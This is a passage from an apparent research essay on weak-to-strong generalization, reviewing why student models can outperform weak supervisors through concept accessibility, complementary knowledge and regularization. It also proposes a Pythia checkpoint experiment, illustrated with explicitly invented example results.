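These labels have a mean squared error of 0.40. A student that clearly represents y but not ζ learns only the 0.6y part, so its error falls to 0.4² = 0.16. If a student clearly represents both y and ζ, it can reproduce the labels exactly, and its error is then 0.40, the same as the supervisor's. A linear probe would recover y perfectly from either student.

The general result assumes that both models train linear functions on fixed activations. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the ceiling model is then approximately

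‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here y is the list of n correct labels. The matrix I − P_w keeps the part of y that the supervisor's main features can't represent, and Pₛ keeps the part of that remainder that the student's main features can. The student therefore repeats the supervisor's mistakes only where its own main features can represent them.

Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure of mismatch, the size of the matrix Pₛ(I − P_w), which can be computed without correct labels. They tested it in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors. The students were a model of molecules with 150 supervisors, a text-embedding model with 22, and Qwen-7B with 28, which they fine-tuned in full on three language tasks. In all three settings, a smaller mismatch was associated with lower student error. For Qwen-7B, they computed the mismatch from activations throughout the model because the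 last layer alone predicted the error less well, which is another reason not to rely on a final-layer probe when the whole student is trained.

Xue and colleagues used the same student throughout each setting, so the concept's accessibility before training was also the same and can't explain any of the differences they found. Part of the correlation may reflect label quality, because better supervisors probably have a smaller mismatch as well as fewer mistakes. The experiments also don't show whether mismatch explains the advantage of larger students, because the student never varied.

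Goel and colleagues suggest that students gain from *complementary knowledge*, meaning that supervisor and student know different things. They measured how similar the two models' answers were before weak training:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Across the pairs of models and tasks, similarity correlated at −0.85 with the student's gain. Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because a student that starts far behind its supervisor tends to agree with it less and also has more to gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for a modest share of the remaining variation, about 12%.

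Goel and colleagues also found that students correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, because two copies of a model trained on the same correct labels would also disagree on close questions. Training a second ceiling model would show how often it answers these questions correctly without the supervisor's help. If the transfer is real, measuring how accessible concepts are in the student will miss part of what makes students better.

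### Gains that need no difference in accessibility

A student can beat a supervisor that has the same features. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse two linear models that differ only in their training examples and in how strongly they penalize large weights. A supervisor whose penalty is too light fits some of the noise in its labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can shrink that noise and make smaller errors. If the supervisor's penalty is at its best value or higher, the student can't beat it this way.

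Moniri and Hassani's account of language models is closer to the usual explanation. A task needs an easy skill specific to it, such as the grammar of an unfamiliar language, and a hard skill useful for many tasks, such as logical reasoning. The supervisor learns only the easy skill. The student already has the hard one from pretraining and learns the easy one from the supervisor's labels. The labels don't need to single out the hard skill, but training must not erase it. Moniri and Hassani prove that both skills are present in the student's weights after one training step, and warn that too much training can remove the hard one. Their proof doesn't compare the student's errors with the supervisor's. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also assumes that the student has latent knowledge, but its guarantee fails if even one of the supervisor's neurons points away from the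 task's direction.

Pretraining isn't strictly necessary either. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student is a nonlinear network that starts from random weights. Some examples contain an easy signal, some a hard one, and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy signal, so it does no better than chance on examples that contain only the hard one. Where both signals are present, the supervisor's labels are mostly right, and the student can learn the hard signal from those examples. It then uses that signal on the examples that contain only the hard one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge theories of this kind but argue that pretraining is still the mechanism that matters for language models. Their early checkpoints support that view, at least for the two preference tasks.

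### How accessibility would account for chess

Chess fits the explanation least well. On the puzzles that Burns and colleagues used, larger students of the weakest supervisors did hardly better than smaller ones, although larger models should know more about chess.

The best chess move may not become more linearly accessible as models get larger. Choosing it requires comparing many lines of play, and a model may encode a lot about chess without storing the result of that comparison in a form that a linear probe can recover. Chess would then be an exception to the claim that scale raises accessibility, but it wouldn't be evidence on whether accessible concepts help students.

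Another possibility is that the best move does become more accessible, but so do the mistakes that weak players make. The models saw many games in pretraining, and predicting the moves of weak players requires some representation of how they play. Labels from a weak supervisor might then fit "the move a weak player would choose" better than "the best move". This would also be consistent with the success of intermediate models, because each one labels puzzles as a slightly stronger player would.

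The best move might also have been accessible and then lost during training. Some large students did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, as Moniri and Hassani's account would predict if training on weak moves erased a skill from pretraining.

Probes could help distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could take puzzles that the supervisor gets wrong and follow each position with the best move, the supervisor's move, or another legal move. One probe would learn to distinguish the best move from the other legal move, and another would do the same for the supervisor's move. If neither probe improves with model size, scale hasn't raised accessibility here. If both improve, the student could learn either of two accessible patterns. If only the probe for the best move improves, greater accessibility wasn't enough to make better students, and a probe after training would show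 whether the concept had been lost. Without these measurements, the accessibility explanation can fit almost any result in chess, so the puzzles neither support nor refute it.

### An experiment with matched students

A more direct test would compare students of different sizes in which the concept is equally accessible. Checkpoints make this possible, because a large model early in pretraining can have the same probe error as a smaller model at the end.

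The Pythia family would be a good place to start. One small finished model would supervise every student, so that all of them learn from the same labels. The students would come from five sizes, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints of each. Before any weak training, the experimenter would measure four things in each student:

- Probe error for the correct answer at five or more relative depths, with the same examples and the same rule for choosing a layer
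- How many labels the probe needs, since this may capture salience better than its final error
- How well a probe can pick out the examples that the supervisor mislabels, separately for each correct answer
- The mismatch with the supervisor, which would test Xue and colleagues' measure on students that vary

Each student would then train on the weak labels, and a copy would train on correct labels to provide the ceiling. With three random seeds, this takes 5 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 240 training runs per task. That is a lot of computation but feasible, since Yao and colleagues' design involves about 4,700 weakly trained students.

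Here are invented results for three of the students, with a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. The last two columns show the student's accuracy under each hypothesis, with PGR in brackets.

| Student | Step | AUROC before weak training | Ceiling | If accessibility explains the size trend | If size matters separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 0.85 | 82% | 78% (67%) | 78% (67%) |
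| 6.9B | 20,000 | 0.85 | 86% | 78% (50%) | 83% (81%) |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 0.93 | 94% | 84% (58%) | 84% (58%) |

In both cases, the finished 6.9B student is six points more accurate than the finished 1.4B student. If accessibility explains the trend, the 6.9B student has no advantage at step 20,000, when its AUROC is also 0.85, and gains all six points as accessibility rises. If size matters separately, the 6.9B student is already five points ahead at equal accessibility, so accessibility can explain at most one point. Real results would probably fall in between.

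PGR would be a misleading outcome measure here. In the first scenario, the two students with equal accessibility are equally accurate, but the larger one has a PGR of 50% and the smaller one 67%, because the larger one's ceiling is higher. Someone who looked only at PGR would conclude that size makes students worse. In the second scenario, the 6.9B student's PGR falls from 81% to 58% with longer pretraining, although its accuracy rises by a point.

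Greater accessibility probably raises the ceiling as well, so PGR divides the student's gain by a quantity that changes with the variable being tested. PGR also depends on how the ceiling is defined. Goel and colleagues propose a ceiling that counts every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model answers correctly. In their experiments, this raises the average ceiling from 86.3% to 89.2% and lowers the overall PGR from 46% to 33%, even though the students are the same. The main outcome should therefore be the student's accuracy on a fixed test set, with the ceiling reported next to it.

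Matching models on probe error may not separate accessibility from other properties, such as evaluation loss. If probe error depends only on parameters and training tokens, every matched pair trades one against the other in the same proportion. If evaluation loss had the same trade-off, it would also be equal within each pair, and the result would support accessibility and loss equally well.

The solution is to use many tasks, because a single model represents some concepts much more accessibly than others. The experimenter could fit

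accuracy = task effect + student effect + b × accessibility

where each combination of size and checkpoint counts as one student. The task effect allows for tasks that are easy for every student, and the student effect for whatever makes a model better at every task. If b is clearly positive and the student effects no longer rise with size, accessibility explains the size trend. If they still rise, larger students have some other advantage. This borrows the strength of Mehri and Schütze's design, which compares pieces of knowledge within the same model.

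Measurement noise can also create a false advantage for size. Probe error is typically higher in small models, so a small model that seems to match a large one may have scored well by luck. The concept would then be less accessible in the small model, and its student would do worse for that reason. We could detect this by choosing the pairs on half of the probe's test examples and checking the match on the other half.

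Even a good match would only show a correlation. An experimenter could change accessibility directly by adding noise to a frozen student's activations along the probe's direction, then training the student's linear classifier on the weak labels. As a control, another copy of the student would get the same amount of noise along a random direction. If accessibility matters, noise along the probe's direction should lower accuracy more, and a large student's accuracy should fall to about that of a smaller student with the same probe error.
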